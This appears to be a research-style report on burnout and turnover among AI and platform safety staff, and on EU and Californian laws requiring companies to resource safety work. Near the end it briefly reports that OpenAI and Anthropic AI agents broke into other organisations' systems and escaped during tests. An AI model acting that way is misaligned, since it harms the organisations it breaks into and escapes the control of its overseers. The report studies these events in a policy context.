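The hate speech studies were possible because anyone with access to the data could collect the same public posts and check the count. But X raised the price of its data feed, and many firms that used to track trends on the platform no longer can. The European Commission later found that X had breached its duties on transparency and researchers' access to data. In July, the Commission announced that it had approved the company's plan to comply (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The plan may let researchers study the later staff cuts.

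Outsiders have never been able to see most conversations with AI models. The closest equivalent on X is the direct message. Over the 16 months that eSafety asked about, X identified only 18 hateful direct messages, all through user reports. The true number was almost certainly far higher. If X had closed the team handling these reports, the count could have dropped to zero and looked like an improvement.

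An AI company may not even get reports of misuse. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a fraudulent email is unlikely to complain about a good answer, and the victim usually can't tell which model wrote it. If the company then cut its misuse team by 80%, it would probably ban fewer accounts, but a fall in bans could also mean that fewer people were abusing the model. Outsiders could still test the model and its filters by sending dangerous requests, but they would learn little about the investigators who connect suspicious activity across many accounts. An outsider would need the company's staffing figures or access to its records to notice that those investigators had gone.

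## Burnout and turnover among safety staff

Safety staff at technology companies often say they have too much work, too little authority and too few colleagues. Researchers have linked these conditions to burnout but have rarely measured how many people burn out or leave. The available retention figures for AI companies cover the whole workforce or all engineers, and they don't show unusually high turnover. But even ordinary turnover can badly damage a safety team, because a team with little formal power depends on its members' knowledge and contacts.

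### What 161 studies found

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who do responsible AI work at companies. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched research databases for more, and followed citations until they found no new ones. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025. Most relied on people's own accounts of their work, with 106 using interviews (27 participants on average) and only two running controlled experiments.

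More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. Teams are short of people, especially designers and policy specialists, and existing jobs are often insecure. Companies assign their engineers to the main models first. Even responsible AI staff who reach senior positions often use their hiring budgets for product development.

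The people who remain take on work outside their formal roles to fill the gaps, and Deng and colleagues call this shortage a major driver of burnout. They cite six studies for that link, far fewer than for the finding about priorities. Interviews also show only what people believe is exhausting them. Following well-staffed and badly staffed teams for a few years would provide better evidence.

Underfunding can shrink a team without burning anyone out. In several studies, practitioners said that colleagues avoided responsible AI because other work came with more resources, and a count of departures would not include these people.

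Conditions have improved in some ways. In the early studies, responsible AI often meant one enthusiast testing a model in spare moments. Since about 2023, researchers have found more dedicated jobs and established testing procedures, and some companies now count safety documentation towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, which gives better evidence of change than comparing different groups. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Studies from 2024 and 2025 also report some improvement in staffing, though practitioners still describe a large gap between their teams and the ones building the models.

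The number of papers doesn't show how many companies are affected, because many of the researchers may have interviewed people at the same few large firms. Frustrated employees may also be more willing to talk. The samples are mostly Western, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives the share of studies that included Americans as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft, which might make them less critical of large technology companies, but their main finding is unflattering to such companies.

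The biggest limitation is that few of the studies cover generative AI. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places that researchers still need to study. An alignment researcher at one of these companies may have more money, more prestige and a more frightening job than someone checking a bank's loan model for bias.

### Good policies, busy product teams

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues show how the low priority given to ethics work strains the people who do it. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The names below are pseudonyms.

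The study's main idea is "decoupling", sociologists' term for a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice. For example, a school principal can require a new teaching method but isn't usually in the classroom to see whether teachers use it. Decoupling can also mean that people follow a policy without achieving its purpose, as when teachers use the new method but pupils learn no more than before. Neither kind requires anyone to lie. A technology company can sincerely publish fairness principles and hire people to apply them, yet leave every launch decision to managers it judges on something else.

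Product managers control the time and money that an ethics review needs. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, found the product teams friendly, but they would tell her they had no time because they had to launch. They also tended to ask for a review only after they had trained the model, when even a modest recommendation could threaten the deadline. Interviewees had much better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage.

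Ethics staff also struggle to win arguments in companies that base decisions on metrics. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by letting harmful material spread than by slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence, so the company carried on as before. Even strong evidence might not have been enough, since Meta closed its anti-scam team for China after the share of banned ads had fallen by half.

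Ethics staff have no formal power, so they rely on persuasion. Kate, another doctoral student, rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and tells them she is there to help make a better product. This approach works when making a product safer also makes it better, but it gives her little to say when it doesn't. It also depends on personal relationships, which reorganisations keep breaking up; James, for example, had three bosses in three months.

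Anyone who objects to a launch therefore takes a personal risk. Promotions depend on launches and headline metrics, and everyone knows who caused a delay. Dave, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected that if something went wrong, he would have to become a whistleblower without protection. He said nobody acknowledged the stress this caused him. Several interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure because they were often the most committed to the work. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported in 2020.

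Ali and colleagues also heard from a director, whom they call Siva, who said he had never needed the fairness team and that a small team couldn't keep auditing every product. He was right about the workload, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. The survey was tiny and informal, but it suggests that some ethics staff are so isolated that product managers at their company don't know they exist.

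### Why trust and safety staff stay

Of the 47 trust and safety professionals whom Shulruff and Menking interviewed, almost three-quarters had at least ten years' experience, and all but two still worked in technology. They were also more senior than most of the workforce, which the TSPA puts at over 100,000 people worldwide, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (2025). Anyone who had burned out and left for good was unlikely to be in the sample, so the interviews are better evidence of how people cope with the work than of how many fail to cope.

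The interviewees described work that never stops and decisions that hurt somebody whatever they choose. Corinne, an investigator, might receive six cases in a day and have to decide which person to help first. Some staff faced threats from the public, and one interviewee said most of her team worked under false names. People in Asian offices could reach decision-makers in the United States for only three or four hours a day, even if they worked late.

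The staff most often said they did the work to protect people. They also enjoyed hard problems, admired their colleagues and liked being able to help millions of users at once. Some also liked the pressure. Amanda said every later job had felt a little boring, and compared herself to an "adrenaline junkie".

This commitment makes it easy for a company to ask too much. Cassie could take sick leave whenever she needed it, but she didn't feel free to, because she knew that if she didn't look at a harmful post, many other people would see it. A generous wellness policy works only if there are enough staff to cover for people who take time off, so hiring another investigator may do more for the team's health than a meditation app. In a TSPA survey that Shulruff and Menking cite, staff considered digital wellness programmes out of touch because they already spent all day at a screen.

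Most of the coping methods were simple. People kept to routines at the start and end of the day, went out to the garden between meetings, and joked with colleagues. At the start of the war in Gaza, one team met every day for three weeks to talk through difficult conversations with customers.

For an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, a former policy expert at Twitter interviewed six Black Americans who had worked in trust and safety at 12 companies between them. Colleagues expected them to speak for all Black users, including in debates about whether to allow particular slurs. One slept badly and lost 30 pounds from stress, and another stopped judging hate speech and changed career path. The author also reports that trust and safety workers fled their homes after the "Twitter Files", a release of internal company messages, led to death threats against them. Yet none of the six said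 they would refuse the job if they had the choice again. The author doesn't claim that the six are representative.

None of these interviewers used a standard burnout questionnaire. Their work makes it plausible that safety staff burn out often, but can't show whether they do so more often than engineers or salespeople at the same companies.

### Moderators and model testers

Content moderators, many of whom work for outside contractors, risk developing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Unlike burnout, which can come from any badly run job, PTSD follows exposure to something traumatic. Since 2013, the standard American diagnostic manual has listed repeatedly viewing horrific images for work as a possible form of such exposure.

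Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence in *I've Seen Enough*. They surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Trained clinical interviewers also assessed 19 moderators in the Seattle area alongside 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support.

| Share of each group | Moderators abroad | US moderators | US comparison group |
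|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| PTSD, by clinical interview | not assessed | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The questionnaire suggests that about a quarter of moderators have PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one of the 19 Americans. A questionnaire can pick up bad sleep and low mood from many causes, which a clinician can ask about. The interviewers still found much more severe trauma symptoms among the moderators than in the comparison group, and about eight times the rate of current mood disorders, though with groups this small, one or two people could change that ratio a lot. The drinking figures were worse in the comparison group, which is another reason not to rely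 too much on any single row.

Among the moderators abroad, those who spent more hours a day on distressing material did not have clearly worse PTSD or depression after the researchers accounted for other working conditions. Moderators who thought their employer cared less about wellness were more depressed. The employer may be partly to blame, but depression can also make people see their workplace more negatively.

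Unhappy people may be more likely to answer a survey. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, largely avoided this problem by getting replies from 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 35% in an earlier survey that anybody could answer online. The online respondents were also older and had been in the job longer, so self-selection may explain only part of the difference.

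The moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points worse on a 40-point scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. This seems to conflict with the finding on hours, but Spence and DeMarco asked moderators how often they saw material they personally found distressing. Someone who is already struggling may find more material distressing. The survey had no comparison group. Half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their well-being had improved.

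These results shouldn't be used to estimate burnout among policy managers or alignment researchers, who mostly don't spend their days looking at violent images. Some red-teamers do, because their job is to make a model produce harmful output before criminals or curious users can. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares them with moderators and notes that red-teamers must also invent the harmful request themselves, examine the result, record how bad it is and start again. In 2024 four of Meta's red-teamers asked an audience of hackers to "be kind to your red teams!" Red-teamers can face both disturbing images, as moderators do, and launch deadlines, as ethics reviewers do, so AI companies have reason to monitor their health separately.

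### Four kinds of exit

A company that wants to keep its safety staff has to know why they leave, and the same resignation rate can have very different causes.

| Kind of exit | Example | What might have kept the person |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout | An investigator who can no longer face the caseload | More colleagues, real time off, a different role |
| Protest | Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over the race to superintelligence | A change in what the company does |
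| Layoff | The engineers Twitter dismissed after Elon Musk bought it | A budget for the job |
| Recruitment by a rival | A researcher who moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic | Better pay, more freedom to publish, a more attractive project |

More therapy sessions won't keep somebody who thinks the company is endangering the world, and a pay rise won't do much for somebody who can't sleep. Mixing up the causes of departures can also mislead outsiders, as when a critic describes every resignation as a protest or a company says that somebody who resigned in protest left for a new opportunity.

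Reasons for leaving can overlap. Dave left because of stress, but the stress came from expecting to have to expose his employer. A researcher might take a rival's offer both for the money and because her last three requests for compute had failed. Exit interviews can also be unreliable, since someone who needs a reference or still owns shares has reason to be polite. Asking the same people again a year later would help.

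Recruitment by a rival differs from other causes of turnover because the person may go on doing safety work. When OpenAI hired its head of Preparedness from Anthropic, Anthropic lost a member of its safety staff but the field did not, though it may have lost a few months of his work while he settled in.

### Is turnover high?

The most widely quoted retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which tracks more than 650 million professionals. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they give the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later. The last column below converts each figure into a constant yearly rate of loss. For example, a company that keeps 64% of its people for two years keeps 80% and loses 20% each year, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

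| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

OpenAI lost people faster than Anthropic or DeepMind but slightly more slowly than Meta, a large, established technology company. Fortune (2025) likewise placed OpenAI's rate closer to those of large companies. OpenAI's turnover was ordinary by that standard, but Meta is only one company, and its layoffs during this period lowered its retention. A better benchmark would compare engineers of similar age and experience at many firms and count layoffs separately. The figures also mostly predate the 2026 departures.

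Another common measure is the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates from the data company Zeki, based on public information about 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the spring of 2023 to roughly 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

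These ratios depend as much on hiring as on departures. If two companies each lose 100 of their 1,000 researchers in a year, their staff are equally likely to leave. But if one company hires 300 people and the other hires 2,200, their ratios are 3 to 1 and 22 to 1.

Nolan's growth figures allow a rough correction. If a company hires *r* people for each one who leaves, and its workforce grows by a fraction *g* in a year, the leavers make up *g*/(*r* − 1) of the staff it started with. Anthropic's research and engineering workforce has grown by about 152% a year, which implies that about 7% left. OpenAI's has grown by about 97%, which implies about 21%. These results are approximate because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025. They put the two companies in the same order as SignalFire's figures, but the gap is about threefold, compared with nearly fourfold between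 the ratios of 5.7 and 22.

Fast growth also makes retention harder to judge, because most employees have had little time to leave. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) made a similar point about the short histories of Anthropic and OpenAI.

AI companies often recruit staff from their rivals. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three competitors: Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) and OpenAI (14%). Current and former staff told Nolan that people left for reasons including money, low morale and the chance to own shares in a company about to go public. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research, which may matter especially to safety researchers who want other companies to use their methods.

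None of these figures is for safety staff alone. The closest is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. At OpenAI's company-wide rate, a group of 30 would lose about 10 people in two years, so a net loss of about 14 looks high. But this is one critic's estimate for a small group during an unusually bad year, and it would be wrong to apply it to safety staff across the industry.

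### What turnover costs a team

When people leave a safety team, it loses knowledge, much of it about what didn't work. The finished product doesn't show which filters the team abandoned, or why it set a threshold at 95% instead of 90%. James couldn't find out what earlier teams at his company had tried, so he risked repeating it. Good records would help, and Deng and colleagues found that companies now keep more of them. But practitioners struggle to keep them up to date when the models change so quickly.

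A safety team's allies elsewhere in the company are harder to replace than its records. If a safety specialist and a friendly product manager each have a 20% chance of leaving or changing jobs in a year, independently of each other, the chance that both are still in place is 64% (0.8 × 0.8) after one year and about 41% after two. A reorganisation can separate them even if neither leaves. A rule that no model can launch without the safety team's signature stays in force through all these changes, so formal authority is most useful to a team with high turnover.

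Departures also add to the work of the people who stay. If a team of ten loses two members and the company doesn't replace them, each of the remaining eight has 25% more work. If the extra work drives out another two, each of the remaining six has 67% more work than at the start. A short hiring freeze can therefore do lasting harm to a team that already has nearly as much work as it can handle.

A safety team may suffer most when it loses the senior person who can win it resources. Morgan, a former ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, said that sometimes no vice president would defend the team when it got in the way of a launch. OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently had even more trouble getting compute after it lost Ilya Sutskever. A company can fill the post in a few weeks, but the new head may need years to earn the same trust from the chief executive. OpenAI has changed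 its safety leaders so often that some may never have had time to earn that trust.

Some turnover is healthy. New people can notice risks that everyone else has got used to, and a team of only machine-learning researchers might benefit from replacing one of them with an engineer from the nuclear industry. People who move between companies also take useful methods with them. A team gets these benefits only if its employer fills the vacancies.

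### Should safety staff leave?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio called on safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies, but many have stayed. One is Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who has himself warned about human extinction.

One argument for leaving applies when a company's safety policies don't affect its launches. The people who work on those policies then mainly make the company look responsible, which helps it attract customers and recruits. Some of their research may also make the models more useful and so speed up the AI race. Training models on human preferences, a method that safety researchers helped to invent, did both. Outside the company, a researcher can publish freely, as Miles Brundage wanted to do when he left OpenAI.

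The usual argument against resigning in protest is that somebody else will take the job and may be less willing to object. The harder it is to find an equally good replacement, the more the team loses when someone leaves and the more pressure the resignation puts on the company. A hundred people leaving together would be much harder to replace than one, so a coordinated departure could succeed where separate resignations failed. It could also leave the company with the same plans and nobody to check them.

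Safety staff lose their inside access when they leave. Someone who tests whether unreleased models can help people make biological weapons can hardly do that from a university. Outside evaluators also need contacts inside the companies. Tomek Korbak was a contact for METR at OpenAI before the company fired him. A researcher who works on theory or public policy gives up much less by leaving.

Insiders can sometimes speak with more authority than critics who have left. The State of AI, a commentary site, pointed out that if Anthropic's share filing played down the danger, the company's own head of alignment science would be on record contradicting it. The OpenAI employees' petition on pacing AI development likewise meant more because its signers still worked there. But the dismissals at OpenAI have made some people doubt whether it is safe to speak, and an insider who is afraid to object has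 much less reason to stay.

Whether safety staff should stay probably depends more on the job than on the company. A tester whose findings have delayed a launch has a good reason to stay, even at a company that behaves badly in other ways. A researcher whose requests for compute have been refused for two years has a much weaker one. Safety staff could keep a private list of decisions that changed because of them and review it once a year, though James would have had none to list.

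## Laws that require companies to resource safety work

Fines and lawsuits come after somebody has been hurt, and a company may reasonably expect to escape them. Lawmakers can instead require it to staff and equip its safety work beforehand. The European Union does this for the largest online platforms in its Digital Services Act, and its voluntary code of practice includes a similar commitment for developers of the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 requires AI companies to publish safety plans and protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't specify what resources a safety team should have. Safety staff can use the European texts to make a good case for a bigger budget, but the texts are hard to enforce because they mostly call for "sufficient" or "appropriate" resources without defining an amount.

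The economist Steven Shavell compared safety rules set in advance with lawsuits brought after harm occurs. He argued that lawsuits work badly when the firm couldn't pay for the harm or its victims are unlikely to sue, and that rules are less effective when the regulator knows much less than the firm about which precautions are worth their cost. Both problems apply to AI companies, so a duty to resource safety work fills a gap left by lawsuits, but how well it works depends on what the regulator can find out.

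### Article 41 of the Digital Services Act

The Act's strictest rules cover only "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Peers, 2026). Article 41 requires each to set up a compliance function independent of the people who run the service (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). This function must have "sufficient authority, stature and resources" and access to the company's management body, usually its board.

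The head of the function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to that body and may warn it about risks. The company can't remove the head without the body's approval. Few of the safety leaders at OpenAI or Meta had such protection. This protection would help most when a product executive wants to remove a difficult colleague. It would help least at a company with an owner like Elon Musk, because his board is unlikely to refuse him.

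However, a compliance function has a narrower job than a safety team. Its officers deal with regulators, organise the yearly independent audit, advise staff on the law and check that the company identifies and reduces its risks. A platform that hired excellent compliance officers could still dismiss a thousand moderators without breaking this part of the article.

The article's last paragraph requires the management body to ensure that the company devotes "adequate resources" to managing the risks its service creates, such as illegal content and harm to children. That should cover moderators and the engineers who build detection software. The body must also spend "sufficient time" on risk management and, under another paragraph, review the company's risk policies at least once a year.

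EU banking law has used almost the same words about banks' risk-management departments since 2013. Bank supervisors can enforce such requirements because they constantly inspect large banks and can order them to hold more capital. The Commission has no comparable routine for supervising platforms.

### The code of practice for AI models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Act's list of duties for these developers doesn't mention staff or compute. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers both, mainly in Commitment 8.

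A company can satisfy Measure 8.1, which deals with authority, by giving four jobs to different people. A board committee oversees risk management, the executives who run research and products answer for the risks they create, another executive monitors those risks, and an internal auditor checks the whole system. The monitoring executive must not also be responsible for research or product development.

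This is awkward for OpenAI, which put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety in July 2026. Judging by her title, she couldn't fill the monitoring role. OpenAI may have given that role to somebody else, and the code allows other arrangements, but it clearly favours a separate monitor over combining research and safety under one executive, as OpenAI did.

Measure 8.2 requires management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with responsibilities under Measure 8.1. The resources must be appropriate to the risks of the company's models, and must include people, money, information and compute. The measure introduces this list with "including", which under the code's glossary marks a minimum, so a company can't make up for a shortage of compute with extra staff.

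An appendix, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, is more specific about the teams that test models. Their members should have, for example, a relevant doctorate or three years' experience. They should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough compute to repeat tests that go wrong, and engineers to fix faulty tests. According to the appendix, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is the only figure in the appendix that an outsider who knew the relevant dates could check.

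The code helps testing teams more than it would have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, because it ties resources to risks from models that a company is developing, using or selling. A company could cut the entire budget of a group studying how to control a system that doesn't exist yet without clearly breaking the code.

### Who has signed, and what signing means

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the resource commitments. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation.

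Signing the code is a weaker commitment than it sounds. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies show that they obey the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that signatories can withdraw at any time. Following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. If a company gives its testers too little computing power, the Commission would have to show that the company had therefore failed in its legal duty to assess or reduce risk.

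A company that refuses to sign the code, like Meta, must still explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, and it may have to say what it does instead of Measure 8.2. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) already compares companies' safety frameworks, including Meta's, with that measure.

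### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework and review it every year. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

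The law requires the framework to describe the company's internal governance but sets no minimum for staff, money or compute. It could still make voluntary promises binding. If a developer's framework promised safety research a fifth of its compute, breaking that promise could violate the law. This gives lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company like OpenAI, which takes in that much about every 13 minutes at its annualised revenue of $40 billion.

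The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

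Outside evaluators are not on that list of recipients, so these rules might give little help to the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October over their handling of confidential information, including Tomek Korbak's dealings with METR. The rules also give little protection to a researcher whose only complaint is a lack of chips, unless the shortage creates a serious danger or breaks the company's published framework.

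The three texts cover the needs of a safety team very unevenly:

| What a team needs | Digital Services Act, Article 41 | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Adequate resources"; qualified compliance officers | Adequate staffing; suggested qualifications | No requirement |
| Compute | Not mentioned | Adequate compute budgets | No requirement |
| Data | Not mentioned | Access to models, information and past results | No requirement |
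| Time before launch | Not mentioned | Usually at least 20 business days for testing | No requirement |
| Authority | Direct access to the board; no veto | Separate monitoring executive; no veto for the team | Protection for some warnings; no veto |

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was over X's paid verification badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. It did not concern staffing, although the Commission had asked X about its shrinking moderation team in 2024 and the number of moderators continued to fall. In its preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements, the Commission came closer to addressing staffing by suggesting better resources for the people who review ads.

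The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A Commission spokesman warned in September that it could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

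The office has so far used its power to ask questions, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered issues such as security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the models, but she did not mention safety teams' budgets.

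The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. It had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January, but the Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

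Those cases may determine how much safety work the resource duties cover. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. But the code expects companies to manage risk throughout development. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will find it hard to protect the budget of any team whose work finishes before a model goes on sale.

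### Do such duties change budgets?

Practitioners think that regulation gets companies to invest in safety work. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and describe regulation as a powerful way to secure that investment. They cite five studies in which practitioners used legal risk to win support from colleagues. This argument works best in companies that already have large legal departments, because those departments can get executives' attention. Some companies hired people and wrote policies before a law took effect.

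That evidence shows which arguments work in meetings, but it doesn't compare budgets before and after a law. A law can evidently help staff win an argument without getting them the people they need. The review also found that in finance, recruitment and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often made fairness tests a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do them. The findings on arguments and fairness tests both draw partly on the same 2022 study.

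European privacy law offers a closer precedent. Since 2018 it has required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer and give that person the resources to do the job. In surveys, AI practitioners consistently rank privacy as their top concern, which suggests that the law changed priorities. But when the European Data Protection Board reviewed the officers' position in 2024, a lack of resources was still among the main problems.

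The size of the likely fine matters too. Suppose a developer could save $300 million a year by underfunding its safety work, and the largest possible fine was $1 billion. A company that cared only about money would obey if it saw more than a 30% chance each year of paying the maximum. If it expected a fine like X's, it would save money by breaking the rule even if the Commission caught it every year. The threat of losing the European market would deter companies far more, but the Commission is unlikely to recall a popular model because a testing team was short of engineers.

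### How a duty becomes a routine

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws were vague, so companies created personnel offices, complaint procedures and written policies. Judges then began to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, even where women and minorities fared no better than before. Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy. Deng and colleagues call this pattern symbolic compliance and think it may already be happening in responsible AI.

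Citron and Waldman argue that trust and safety is turning into compliance paperwork. They draw on that fieldwork and on Danielle Citron's years of advising technology companies.

This could happen under Article 41. A platform could appoint a compliance chief, have its board approve a risk policy each year, and have an auditor confirm that both exist, without anyone having to check whether a moderator can answer a complaint in Polish. The paperwork can also take people away from safety work. If a company with 100 safety staff hires 20 more but assigns 50 people to writing reports, its headcount rises by a fifth while the number preventing harm falls from 100 to 70.

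Paperwork can still help, because if a safety chief has to tell the board in writing that the team lacks compute, the board can't later say it didn't know. The record may also reach a court or a regulator. That gives directors a personal reason to read it, but it also gives lawyers a reason to discourage people from writing it, as at Meta.

### Why "sufficient" is hard to enforce

A regulator that wants to punish a company for giving safety work too few resources has to show how much would have been enough. Whether the company had an accident that year doesn't settle this, so it can defend almost any amount.

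The code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing risk, so the regulator still has to decide what counts as suitable and necessary. The definition allows companies to rely on best practice, which the code defines as what the developers themselves accept as best. If all of them cut their safety teams in the same year, the standard could fall too.

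Still, there are good reasons for vague wording. A fixed staffing requirement would be too high for a small developer and too low for OpenAI, and it would soon be out of date. Courts have long applied vague standards such as "reasonable care", and each decision makes the next one easier to predict, but there are no decisions yet about safety resources at AI companies. Deng and colleagues prefer rules that make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on known risks, because rigid templates encourage box-ticking.

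### A duty that somebody could check

Lawmakers could avoid the argument over what is sufficient by requiring companies to disclose the resources they give to safety work. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each EU language, which is how outsiders know that X had one Polish speaker. X still went on cutting moderators, so disclosure makes cuts visible but does not prevent them.

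For an AI company, the most useful figure would be the share of compute that goes to safety work. The rule would need to define this share more precisely than OpenAI's 20% pledge, which left unclear what the total was and when the safety team would get its share. It could divide the compute that safety staff used in a quarter by the company's total compute use for that quarter.

A law should also measure computing power by work done rather than hours on a chip. Suppose a company uses 900,000 hours on new chips and 100,000 hours on old chips that do a fifth as much work per hour. If its safety staff get 5,000 of the new-chip hours and 45,000 of the old, they have 5% of the hours but only 1.5% of the computing power, because their share is equivalent to 14,000 new-chip hours out of a total of 920,000.

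A single total could still mislead, because some safety work grows automatically with the number of customers. These invented shares of a company's compute show the problem:

| Safety work | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring customers' use | 3% | 4.5% |
| Testing new models | 1% | 1% |
| Research on controlling future systems | 1% | 0.2% |
| Total | 5% | 5.7% |

The company could truthfully announce that safety's share had gone up, although it had cut long-term research by four-fifths. Reporting each category on a separate line would reveal the cut. Companies would also be tempted to relabel product work as safety, since training a model to follow instructions serves both purposes. An auditor with access to records and staff, like the one in Meta's settlement, could check whether work was in the right category.

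Disclosure might backfire if a company that uses 5% of its computing power for safety work learns that its rivals use 1% and decides it can cut back. A legal minimum would limit such cuts, but companies would probably treat the minimum as the right amount, and some would run pointless experiments to reach it. Nobody knows enough yet to choose a good number. A few years of comparable figures would at least show how much computing power companies give to safety work and whether the share falls when chips are scarce.

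The AI Office may not need a new law to begin. Under the code, a developer's report on each model must describe the resources its testing teams received, and the office gets that report almost entirely unredacted. The public gets only a summary, which can omit the resources. The office could ask every developer for the same figures in the same format and publish at least the range. It can also check the figures against what insiders report. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The AI Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers, and it is much easier to prove that a figure is false than that a budget is insufficient.
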